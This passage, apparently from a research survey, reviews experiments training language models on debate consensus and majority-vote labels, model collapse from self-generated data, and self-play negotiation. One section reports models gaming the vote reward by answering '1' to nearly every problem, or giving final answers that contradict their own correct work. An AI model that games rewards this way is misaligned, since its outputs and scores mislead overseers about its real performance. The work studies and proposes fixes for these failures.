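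The researchers estimate that better reasoning accounts for 69% to 100% of the gains in individual accuracy. For Qwen-2B on MATH, they attribute none of the 12.2-point gain to finishing more responses. Yet when they doubled the response limit from 256 to 512 tokens, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 10.4% to 32.8%, a larger gain than training had produced. Their estimate therefore seems to understate how much the limit had lowered the model's accuracy.

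| Accuracy of one copy (%) | Untrained, 256 tokens | Trained, 256 tokens | Untrained, 512 tokens | Trained, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 10.4 | 22.6 | 32.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 27.0 | 54.8 | 47.4 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 32.0 | 53.2 | 60.8 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 80.4 | 76.8 | 76.6 |

With the higher limit, training still helped Qwen-2B a great deal. For Llama-3B, the gain on MATH shrank from 21.2 points to 6.4, and the gain on GSM8K disappeared. Some further tests used a limit of 2,048 tokens, enough for every response to finish. In those tests, training raised Qwen-2B's accuracy from 50.8% to 75.5% on GSM8K, but only from 48.2% to 54.4% on MATH.

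Some of the gains also came from formatting, because the scoring script accepted only answers written inside a box. Qwen-2B gained 59.6 points on CommonsenseQA, 38.2 of them from putting answers in the required form. Reasoning did improve, but by less than the headline figures suggest, and in some cases by much less.

### Consensus labels compared with answer keys

Samanta and colleagues tested whether training on correct answers works better than training on the consensus, which may often be wrong. They used four models, two sets of problems and all four training methods. Training on correct answers led to more accurate debates in 16 of the 32 comparisons, training on the consensus did so in 15, and one was a tie. In two of the comparisons, KTO training on correct answers left Llama-3B far below its untrained score. Without those two, correct answers had an average advantage of just 0.2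 points.

This is surprising because most of the consensus labels on MATH were probably wrong. Untrained debates got only 32% to 44% of the test questions right, and the training questions came from the same dataset. One explanation is that much of the improvement comes from something that both kinds of label reward, such as finishing on time. Another is that wrong labels do little harm on new questions. A model that learns a wrong answer to one sum won't necessarily get other sums wrong. The damage would carry over only if the model had picked up a general habit, such as dropping the last step. Tests on new questions would therefore miss most of the entrenchment that the mathematical models predict for the training questions.

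Subramaniam and colleagues report that their method outperforms STaR, an earlier method that trains a single model on solutions checked against an answer key. But they compare a debate among several trained models with one STaR model answering alone. A single model trained with their method, also answering alone, scored lower than STaR in seven of nine comparisons. With GPT-3.5 on MATH, for example, it scored 48.9% and STaR scored 53.0%. This comparison isn't entirely fair either, because STaR had the advantage of training for several rounds.

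### Debate labels compared with simple votes

Samanta and colleagues also used DPO to train models on labels from a vote on the copies' first answers. Training on debates led to higher individual accuracy than this in all eight combinations of model and test, by 1.4 to 14.4 points. DPO training on debates also led to higher accuracy than GRPO training on first votes in six of the eight combinations, and the other two differences were within the variation between runs.

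The DPO comparison is the more informative of the two, but its two versions differ in more than the label. Only the debate version includes peers' answers in the training prompt. Its responses may also be more complete under the tight token limit, because a copy that has read a finished solution can write a shorter one. Untrained copies of Qwen-2B got 7.7% of the MATH problems right on their first attempt and 21.5% after reading their peers' work. Debate seems to produce better training data under this limit, but the experiment can't show how much of the benefit comes from the copies correcting each other.

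### Second and later rounds

A trained model can debate copies of itself again to produce new labels, but the results of repeating this process vary widely. When Subramaniam and colleagues trained separate generators and critics, Phi-3's accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8% after one round of training to 66.0% after five, and Mistral's rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. When a single model was trained on all the agents' responses, its accuracy peaked after one round and then fell.

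The first round of MACA training raised the accuracy of debates by an average of 12.1 points across eight combinations of model and test, and the next two rounds together added only 1.1.

Srivastava and colleagues found no benefit from a second round of training. They repeated the training for four models on two tests. In seven of these eight cases, even the best second-round run scored below the first-round headline score, and in the eighth it tied. Llama-3B lost the most, falling as low as 23.0% on GSM-Plus. In Qwen-1.5B, a higher temperature coincided with a larger shift in the model's probabilities and more forgetting.

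The debates among copies that had trained twice are more worrying than the individual scores. On GSM-Plus, they were less accurate than debates among untrained copies:

| Accuracy of debates on GSM-Plus (%) | Untrained copies | After one round of training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 53.3 | 53.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen-3B | 68.0 | 70.3 | 63.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 74.2 | 77.0 | 69.9 |

Debate appears to have lowered Qwen-3B's accuracy. In its four second-round runs, the model scored between 65.7% and 68.0% alone, while its debates scored between 63.4% and 64.5% under four different settings. Deference could explain the drop, if copies of the model gave up right answers for their peers' wrong ones. Shared errors alone would have stopped debate from helping, but shouldn't have lowered accuracy.

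Another possible explanation is that training only on prompts without peers made these copies worse at handling the long prompts of a debate, as Ministral was in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments. The case also involves only one model and one test. On GSM8K, debates among the same twice-trained copies were about as accurate as the model alone.

### Where the extra agreement comes from

In MACA, the share of debates that ended unanimously rose from 13.4% to 43.4%, though this figure covers only Qwen-2B on GSM8K. The accuracy of the group's answer in that setting rose from 49.6% to about 58%. Part of the increase in unanimity came from a drop in unreadable responses, from 13.8% to 0.6%, and not from persuasion or deference, because a copy that gives no readable answer can't agree with anyone. Samanta and colleagues also report a figure of 27.2%, which seems to be how often the trained copies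 were unanimous before reading each other's answers. If so, well over half of the trained copies' unanimity existed before they debated.

Tests without any debate support this. The researchers had a model answer each question 20 times and measured the share of answers that matched the most common one. With no effective token limit, this share rose from 51.4% to 76.4% for Qwen-2B on GSM8K. The model had probably learned to solve more of the problems, since accuracy rose by almost the same amount. Deference can't explain the increase, because the model saw no peers' answers.

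In the experiments of Subramaniam and colleagues, by contrast, agreement rose as accuracy fell. They measured the diversity of responses in four ways:

- **Answers:** the share of agents whose final answer differs from the majority's.
- **Likelihood:** how improbable one critic finds the responses of the other critics.
- **Divergence:** how far apart the agents' responses are in probability, as estimated by a separate model.
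- **Embeddings:** how much the responses that reach the majority's answer differ when another model converts them into vectors.

With separate generators and critics, diversity held steady or increased over five rounds by all of these measures. The single model's diversity dropped sharply, although its accuracy had already peaked. The researchers measured the single model's agreement by having it answer three times without any exchange, which again rules out deference. The pattern looks like answer collapse. Only the first of the four measures concerns answers, and it treats all disagreement the same, so none of them shows whether the separately trained models still made the same mistakes.

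If copies become more alike, they should gain less from debating. Across five of the models Srivastava and colleagues tested, debate beat a single copy on GSM-Plus by an average of 6.8 points before training and 0.2 points after one round. The comparison is rough because it uses the favorable headline figures for the trained models' individual scores. Each copy may have learned to do alone what it previously needed debate to do, in which case nothing was lost, or the copies may no longer have differed enough to catch each other's mistakes.

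Another comparison by Samanta and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on how training changes a copy's response to its peers. They trained models with DPO, either with or without peers' answers in the prompt, and then let the copies debate. Copies trained without peers' answers gained an average of 3.4 points from reading them, compared with 6.2 points for copies trained with them. The difference was largest for Llama-8B on MATH, where the gain was 1.6 points after training without peers' answers and 11.4 points after training with them.

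Training on debates therefore taught these copies to make more use of their peers. They may have become better at recognizing sound arguments, or they may have learned to follow the majority, which also makes a copy more accurate on average because a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single answer. Following the majority improves the individual copies but not the vote, so the vote's accuracy helps distinguish these explanations. Including peers' answers in training raised the average copy's final accuracy by 2.3 points and the vote's by 1.1. This suggests that both explanations are partly right, though the differences are small and varied between models.

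### The missing test of resistance

None of these measurements shows how a trained copy responds when its peers agree on a wrong answer. Srivastava and colleagues measured sycophancy before training but reported only accuracy for the debates after training. The unanimity figures for MACA don't separate right answers from wrong ones. No published study appears to have measured resistance to a wrong majority before and after this kind of training. Without such a test, higher agreement and accuracy after training don't establish whether the models have become more deferential.

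Besides counting how often copies switch answers, the test would need a condition without peers, like the one Hao and colleagues used with untrained copies. Training makes a model's answers more stable, so a trained copy might switch less often overall even if peers had become a more common reason for switching.

Batra and colleagues' experiments with untrained copies provide another baseline. When most copies started with the same wrong answer, they all agreed on it by the end of the debate 76% of the time, for both Qwen and Llama. When the copies reconsidered without communicating, they all settled on it 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama. A wider gap after training on debates would mean that the copies had become worse at resisting each other's mistakes, even if their overall accuracy had improved.

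## Experiments that reward the majority answer

Some experiments train only on the majority label, without the conversation. If the model's answers still converge on mistakes, deference to peers is not the cause, because the model never sees their answers.

The method goes back to *TTRL*, in which Zuo and colleagues trained models on the test questions themselves without showing them the answers. They called it test-time reinforcement learning, and later researchers have also used it on separate training questions. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use the following version:

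1. The model answers a question 64 times, each time without seeing its other answers.
2. A script extracts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the label.
3. The script keeps 32 of the responses, and the model trains on them with GRPO, earning a reward for those that match the label.
4. The updated model casts the votes the next time the question comes up.

The last step closes a loop. An answer that wins the vote becomes more probable, which makes it more likely to win again.

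### Early gains and later collapse

The early gains were impressive. Liao and colleagues list scores in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, and from 7.7% to 15.8% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult US high-school competition. Some of the largest gains probably reflect shorter or more readable answers. Qwen3-4B, for example, went from 0.0% to 36.4% on AIME. If it had never reached a right answer before training, there would have been none to reward. More likely, many of its responses before training hit the limit of 2,560 tokens.

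Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded four models for matching the majority. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compare the approximate final scores on MATH-500 with those from training on an answer key:

| Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | Untrained | Trained on votes | Trained on answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.7 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
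| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 43.0 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43 | 78.5 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52 | 71 | 86.5 |

Rewarding the majority answer produced at least three-quarters of the gain from rewarding answers that matched the answer key for the first three models, but only 55% for Qwen3-14B. Shafayat and colleagues also found that accuracy can rise at first and then collapse.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, saw the same rise and fall in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. The labels' accuracy was already declining before the models' accuracy dropped sharply. Training stayed stable when the researchers used an answer key to leave out every question with a wrong label, which suggests that wrong labels were the main cause of the collapse.

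### How one answer can take over every question

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight responses per problem. Each response could earn one point for matching the majority and one for a readable answer. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered nearly every problem with "1", which is the right answer to about 2.4% of them. Anyone watching only the reward or the level of agreement would have thought training was going well.

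After training on majority votes, the model could still work through a problem correctly but give a final answer that didn't match its work. One problem was to find the sum of the two x-values at which a curve has vertical asymptotes. The model correctly found −2/3 and −1, added them to get −5/3, and then gave its final answer as 1.

This happens because the reward depends only on the answer, which is also the easiest part of a response to change. The penalty for moving away from the reference model adds up over every token, so it is much larger for rewriting a long solution than for changing the one or two tokens inside the answer box. Ye and colleagues measured the two separately and found that the answer tokens moved away from the reference model sharply during training, while the reasoning tokens moved much more slowly.

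An answer can spread from one question to others because the model uses the same weights for all of them. A small whole number such as 1 is a plausible answer to many problems. Each time it wins a vote, the update can make it slightly more probable on every problem, including those where it had little support. The earlier calculation, in which each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, leaves out this effect because it treats each question separately.

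Once every response is the same, training cannot undo this. GRPO has no differences to compare, and when a response occasionally differs, GRPO makes it less probable. The outcome resembles collusion, since every copy earns the maximum reward for a useless answer, but it requires no communication or planning.

Larger models may only delay the problem. With Qwen3-14B-Base, accuracy on a validation set rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%.

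### Agreement without accuracy

Wang and colleagues, who distinguished unlucky votes from majorities that stay wrong however many samples one draws, found a similar failure on harder problems. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, and almost all of the labels were wrong throughout. The share of responses giving the most common answer rose to nearly 100%, while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. Because accuracy started so low, the result mainly shows that agreement can become almost complete when hardly any answers are correct.

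Models that started with more right answers did better on the same problems:

| Accuracy on AIME 2025 (%) | Before training on votes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.3 | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.8 | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 8.0 | 15.2 |

Answers can also converge while average accuracy stays almost the same. When Ye and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on votes, its average accuracy on AIME 2024 went from 6.9% to 6.7%, but the number of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 7 of 30 to 2. Two out of 30 is also 6.7%, so the trained model apparently solved those two problems on every attempt and never solved the other 28. If copies of this model debated the five problems it could no longer solve, none of them would have the right answer to offer.

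### Wrong majorities on harder questions

Wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. Wilson and colleagues provide figures for untrained Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Problems | Majority answer wrong |
|---|---|
| All of MATH-500 | 25% |
| The hardest level of MATH-500 | 49% |
| First batch of training problems | 66% |

The last figure isn't strictly comparable because it comes from votes among 16 responses instead of 64, and about a third of those responses had no readable answer. But Liao and colleagues also found that the share of wrong majorities rose sharply from easier to harder tests.

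Voting over more responses doesn't solve this. Ye and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 64 responses per problem in a version of their own method, and the average scores across nine benchmarks were 34.4%, 34.7% and 34.4%, respectively. Training with 64 responses took about five times as long as with 8.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on labels of which two-thirds were wrong. Surprisingly, after 20 steps the model had improved on problems it had not trained on. Of the 66 hardest-level problems where the majority answer had been wrong, 13 (20%) now had a correct majority, compared with about 7% when the researchers drew a new set of responses without further training. Only 3 of the 68 correct majorities became wrong.

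Their explanation is that each update sums the gradients from many questions, where a gradient is a direction in which to adjust all of the model's weights. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so a wrong label has little effect on its own question. For 82% of the questions with a wrong label in the first batch, the combined update was still expected to make the right answer more likely.

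What matters is whether the errors add up. If wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while the useful parts of the gradients reinforce each other. Wilson and colleagues express this as

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)·ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)·ρ_g].

The symbols have the following meanings:

- R is the size of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update that correct labels would give.
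- ε is the share of questions with a wrong label, and B is the number of questions in the batch.
- s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the error in one question's gradient and of one question's correct gradient.
- ρ_e and ρ_g measure how well the errors, and the correct gradients, line up from one question to another. Zero means that they share no direction.

Suppose two-thirds of the labels are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors share no direction, R is 0.33 with 256 questions and 0.11 with 2,560, so larger batches steadily reduce the damage. If ρ_e is also 0.02, R is 0.69 with 256 questions and 0.67 with 2,560, and no batch size lowers it much further.

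In Qwen3-4B-Base, correct gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as with random rewards. Across five untrained models, the estimated cosine between the vote-based update and the correct update was about 1 for large batches, so the two pointed in nearly the same direction.

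The most convincing test changed the pattern of the errors but not their number. Wilson and colleagues took correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses and reversed some of them, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right:

| Rewards reversed | Cosine, chosen at random | Cosine, chosen by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
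| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error. The update kept the correct direction even when 30% of the rewards were wrong at random, but it pointed slightly away from that direction when the same share of errors was chosen by length.

### Testing the explanation against the failures

The explanation holds only if errors share no direction across questions and don't build up over time, and either condition can fail. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model that collapsed to "1", passed Wilson and colleagues' test before training, with a cosine of 0.997. Passing the test evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid collapse during training, though the two studies used different training problems.

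By the end of that collapse, the errors must have had a great deal in common, since wrong votes for "1" on thousands of problems all reward the same token. Wilson and colleagues were unlikely to see this because their runs lasted 26 steps, while Ye and colleagues' main runs lasted about 350 steps with a peak learning rate three times as high. The errors did build up slightly in the short runs. Between steps 3 and 11, errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for correct gradients. A shared component that small could be harmless for 26 steps and still matter after several hundred. This account is consistent with the collapse, but it has not predicted one, and nobody has measured how well the errors line up during one.

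The AIME 2025 experiment violated the condition more plainly. Wang and colleagues trained on the same 30 problems for 240 passes, so an error on one problem could repeatedly push the weights in the same direction. Each batch contained 24 questions, but Wilson and colleagues estimated that the correct signal needed roughly 40 to 70 to stand out in the three models for which they made an estimate. The correct signal was also very weak. Most of the 30 problems must have received no correct responses, which leaves GRPO with nothing to reinforce even when it has an answer key. Repetition alone doesn't prevent improvement, however, because the larger Qwen2.5 model and the math-specialized one improved under the same schedule.

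Another comparison suggests that collapse is more likely when questions share candidate answers. Llama-3.2-3B started at 40.3% on MATH-500 and at 43.5% on the math questions in MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice. Vote-based training raised the MATH-500 score to 57.4%, but the MMLU-Pro run collapsed. In multiple-choice tests, the same few letters are possible answers to every question, which would make it easier for the model to converge on one letter regardless of the question. But the MMLU-Pro run also involved about five times as many updates, so the longer training could be the cause instead.

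Even over 20 steps, training on votes was less effective than training on an answer key. On MATH-500, votes raised the accuracy of a single response from Qwen3-4B-Base by 24 points, compared with 26 for the answer key. The accuracy of a majority vote among 64 responses rose by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 with the answer key. When a model learns from its own votes, its labels therefore improve much more slowly than its single responses.

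### Fixes for vote-based training

One remedy, from Ye and colleagues, is to keep the majority reward but exclude the tokens inside the answer box from the update. To earn more reward, the model has to change the reasoning that leads to the answer. They also base each answer's reward on the share of responses that gave it, so a popular minority answer earns some reward. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the method remained stable over ten passes through the training problems, and accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on an answer key. Giving the answer tokens a quarter of the normal update was also safe, but half led to a gradual decline and three-quarters to a rapid collapse.

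Masking removes only the easiest way of increasing agreement. It doesn't correct the labels, so reasoning that leads to a wrong majority answer still earns a reward. When the researchers graded the reasoning instead of the answer, using separate models trained to score reasoning steps, all three versions collapsed within about 40 training steps.

Liao and colleagues try to improve the labels with tools. A second model turns each solution into a short Python program, and if the program's result matches the solution's answer, that answer gets five votes instead of one. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, a gain of one and a half problems out of 30. On logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, votes alone lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while votes backed by a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

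A model can also write its own checks. This produced nearly the whole gain on AIME for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, but less than a fifth of it for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The checks were also unreliable. The second model judged only about 73% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's solutions correctly. Discarding every solution that failed a check worked less well than giving extra votes to those that passed.

A third option is to obtain correct answers for some of the questions, as Wang, Lu and colleagues did for 20% of them. When they chose these questions at random and used votes for the rest, training still collapsed. Training on the random 20% alone worked better than adding the vote-labeled questions. Their own method trains a small classifier to predict which votes are reliable. It keeps those votes, gets correct answers where a wrong vote would distort the update most, and drops the remaining questions.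 This recovered 88% of the difference between training on votes and training on a full answer key for the 8-billion-weight model, and 55% for the 4-billion-weight model.

| Accuracy (%) | Votes only | With the fix | Full answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer masking, Qwen3-1.7B, nine benchmarks | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Answer masking, Qwen2.5-7B, nine benchmarks | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |
| Tool checks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 20.8 | Not reported |
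| 20% correct labels, Qwen3-4B, six math tests | 32.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 20% correct labels, Qwen3-8B, six math tests | 36.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

The table understates what masking achieves. For methods that collapsed, Ye and colleagues reported the best score before the collapse, and finding that point requires an answer key. The masking scores, however, come from a version in which the model also compares pairs of its own solutions.

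### What changes when the copies talk

Training on debates also carries the shared-error risk, because a consensus label rewards the group's answer whether or not the group discussed it. Errors can reinforce themselves faster when the labels change more often. Samanta and colleagues fix their labels before each round of training, so a model that began answering "1" to everything would lose most of its reward until the next round. But fixed labels can also make training less effective. In Wilson and colleagues' run, labels from the untrained model were almost as accurate as fresh votes, yet they produced only 63% of the progress that correct labels would have made, compared with 98% for fresh votes.

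Copies that talk to each other might also catch errors that a vote would miss. A copy reading the asymptote solution could notice that −5/3 had turned into 1. Ye and colleagues found some evidence for this by showing the model two of its own solutions and asking for a final answer without new reasoning. After some training, it gave the right answer about 90% of the time when at least one of the two solutions had it, although this figure may include easy pairs in which both were right. Counting these extra answers made the labels more accurate, and removing them lowered average scores by 0.3 to 0.9 points. Samanta and colleagues also got better results with debates than with first votes, although their tight token limit makes this harder to interpret.

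The comparisons are much simpler than a debate. The model sees only two solutions, so there is no majority to follow. Every pair appears in both orders, which matters because early in training the model strongly preferred whichever solution came second. In a full debate, copies of a model can see which answer most of their peers support, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found that the copies agreed more after debate than after private revision.

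Extra agreement of this kind would make training worse if it gave the errors a common pattern, for instance if debates tended to favor the longest or most confident response. In the tests with reversed rewards, reversing 10% of rewards chosen by response length distorted the update more than reversing 30% at random. A debate that halved the number of wrong labels could therefore still produce worse training data than a simple vote. Wilson and colleagues' method could check this by comparing the updates from debate labels and vote labels with the correct update on the same responses.

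## Experiments on repeated training with self-generated text and dialogue

Rewarding the majority answer makes a model converge because the leading answer becomes more and more likely. Even without a reward, a model can stop producing some answers when it trains repeatedly on its own output. Research on this process, known as model collapse, mostly concerns ordinary text and images, but a few groups have trained models on their own conversations.

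### How rare content disappears

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of models, each on text that the previous one had written. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. Three kinds of error build up over the generations:

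- **Sampling:** a finite dataset can miss rare content by chance.
- **Expressivity:** a model may be unable to represent the data, as when a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks.
- **Learning:** the training procedure may miss the best fit, even with unlimited data.

Sampling error alone can cause collapse. Suppose that 1 of 20 answers in a dataset expresses a certain view, and that a model trained on them reproduces this 5% share exactly. If that model writes 20 answers to train the next one, the chance that none expresses the view is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In that case the view is lost permanently, because the next model has no example to learn from. If the view remains, it can be lost the same way in the next generation, so the chance that it has disappeared rises to 52% after two generations and 61% after three.

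The view's expected share stays at 5%, like the average belief in the model of debate as belief updating. But the process stops only when all 20 answers are the same, so the view has a 95% chance of eventually disappearing and a 5% chance of taking over.

Larger samples slow this down. With 100 answers, the chance of losing the view in the first generation is 0.6%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the average time until total collapse is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy, a measure of how varied the data are. For a view that starts with a 5% share, a standard approximation puts this average at about 8 generations with 20 answers and 400 with 1,000. They argue that with as much text as the internet holds, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

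Training on debates offers less protection, because each question gets only a few answers. If a model gives a particular answer 5% of the time, three copies of it will all miss that answer in 86% of cases, while 64 independent attempts will all miss it in 4%. But the example exaggerates how permanent the loss is, because a real network doesn't just copy the frequencies in its latest dataset and may still occasionally give an answer that was missing from one round.

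In the main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue passages from those articles and trained the next model on the results. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model drifted into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Performance on real text got worse, but only slightly if each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Schaeffer and colleagues note that even without that 10%, the error rose and then leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which many definitions would not count as collapse.

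Chance reduced variety in this experiment, and so did generating the text by beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing words at random, so unusual wording was less likely to reach the next dataset than its probability under the model would suggest.

### Keeping the original data

In these experiments, each generation's output mostly or entirely replaced the previous data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with adding the new output to all the earlier data. The researchers trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on simple children's stories, starting each generation from scratch. The error on held-out stories rose each time the data was replaced, but stayed the same or fell when the data accumulated. The larger size of the accumulated dataset explained only part of this difference,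 because error still rose, though more slowly, when the researchers used equally large datasets of purely new output.

The researchers also proved a result for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then generates the data for the next one. After n generations, the expected error is

[σ²d / (T − d − 1)] · n if new data replace the old, and

[σ²d / (T − d − 1)] · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if they accumulate.

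Here σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of input variables, and T is the number of examples that each generation adds. The noise from generation i affects only a fraction 1/i of the accumulated data, so its contribution to the squared error is 1/i². The sum can never exceed π²/6:

| Generations | Error with replacement | Error with accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
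| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | 1.64 |

The figures are multiples of the first generation's error.

Accumulation would also preserve the view in the earlier example, because the original answer that expressed it would stay in the pool. The view's share could become very small but never zero. As in Pólya's urn, each batch of 20 new answers would change the overall shares less than the previous one did.

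A model can stop producing rare content even when its average error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with images of faces, accumulating data preserved major differences, such as gender, but the models seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) likewise found, in the theoretical paper *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, that models trained only on synthetic data inevitably collapse, but that collapse can be avoided if the synthetic share stays below a certain level. After reviewing the literature, Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that a catastrophic rise in average error is unlikely for models trained on accumulating web data. They still expect rare content to disappear, but say it is unclear how much and how quickly.

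*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) shows that such losses can be hard to notice. The experiments mixed fresh real data into every generation and distorted some of the synthetic data. In one experiment with images of clothing, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the output as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The classifier was labeling distorted images of other items as bags, while typical bags had drifted out of the category. A count of dissenting answers in debates could mislead in the same way if garbled answers replaced well-argued ones.

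Training on debates or votes is usually closer to replacing earlier data than to accumulating it, because the current copies of the model produce each round's data. But the model starts with weights learned from human text, and when researchers penalize it for moving away from the original model, the penalty can help preserve what it had learned.

### Filtering synthetic data

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes, and what they discard affects the result. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied filtering by an outside verifier, which could be a person or a better model. In their theory, the verifier has its own estimate of the truth and accepts only examples close enough to what that estimate predicts. Repeated training pulls the model toward the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier speeds this up but does not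 change where the model ends up.

Repeated training with an inaccurate verifier can make a model more accurate at first and then less accurate. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model starts at 8. If each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's, the model's next four estimates will be 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81, approaching 11. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds and then rises toward 1.

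Yi and colleagues tested this kind of filtering with a model that generated handwritten digits. They first trained it on 500 real images, then repeatedly on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, a standard measure of the generator's image error fell to 21.17 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped earlier or reversed. Filtering also helped a small language model write better news summaries, but that filter relied on comparing each summary with a human-written one.

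A consensus label acts as a verifier that uses no outside information. If the original model produces the labels and they stay fixed, the theory suggests that training will pull the copies toward the original consensus, including its mistakes. If the copies keep producing new labels, the verifier's estimate changes as the model changes. In the regression example, a filter centered on the model's own estimate would trim the data equally on both sides, making the data more uniform without bringing the model closer to the truth. Majority votes add some information when they are more accurate than a single copy, which may explain why training on them helps at first.

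Filters can also select for variety instead of accuracy. In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own writing for six generations. In each generation, the model wrote 80 documents and trained on 40 of them. Mitchell compared three ways of choosing the 40: at random, by how uncertain the model was about each next word, and by how little the text repeated itself. The last method finds the shortest phrase at each point in a document that has not already appeared, and longer phrases indicate more repetition.

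| Sixth generation, compared with random selection | Chosen by model uncertainty | Chosen for low repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Different three-word phrases | +7% | +42% |
| Vocabulary | +4% | +30% |
| Repeated four-word phrases | −3% | −19% |

None of the changes in the middle column was statistically significant. The comparison favors the repetition filter because the filter selects for much the same property that the tests measure. The comparison also doesn't show whether rare ideas survived. Copies could defend the same wrong answer in many different phrases, so varied wording is not good evidence of independent judgment.

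### Training on negotiations

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had copies of GPT-3.5 negotiate over a few books, hats and balls. Each copy received its own private point value for each kind of item. The copies exchanged messages and then submitted separate proposals for dividing the items. If the proposals didn't match, neither copy scored anything.

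If the items were worth X points to one player and Y to the other, the first player's reward was X + λY, and the second player's was Y + λX. The researchers used three values of λ:

- With λ = 1, the game was cooperative, because both players received the total.
- With λ = 0, it was mixed. Each player wanted a larger share, but both needed a deal.
- With λ = −1, it was strictly competitive, because one player's gain was the other's loss.

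The experiment ran for up to ten rounds. In each round, copies of the model played 500 games, and the model then trained to imitate the dialogues with above-average scores. The rules of the game determined the reward, so this experiment tests training on a model's own dialogues without using consensus as a label.

| | Between copies, before → after | With people, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, mixed game | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
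| Average score, cooperative game | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Games ending in a deal, mixed | 6.8% → 96.4% | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Games ending in a deal, cooperative | 6.8% → 91.0% | 32.7% → 64.0% |

Training raised scores between copies of the model about 14-fold in the mixed game and 17-fold in the cooperative one, largely because untrained copies almost never reached a deal. They made invalid proposals, invented items and contradicted what they had just agreed. Training mostly fixed these mistakes. According to ratings by GPT-4, the share of inconsistent messages fell from 27% to 6% in the mixed game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one.

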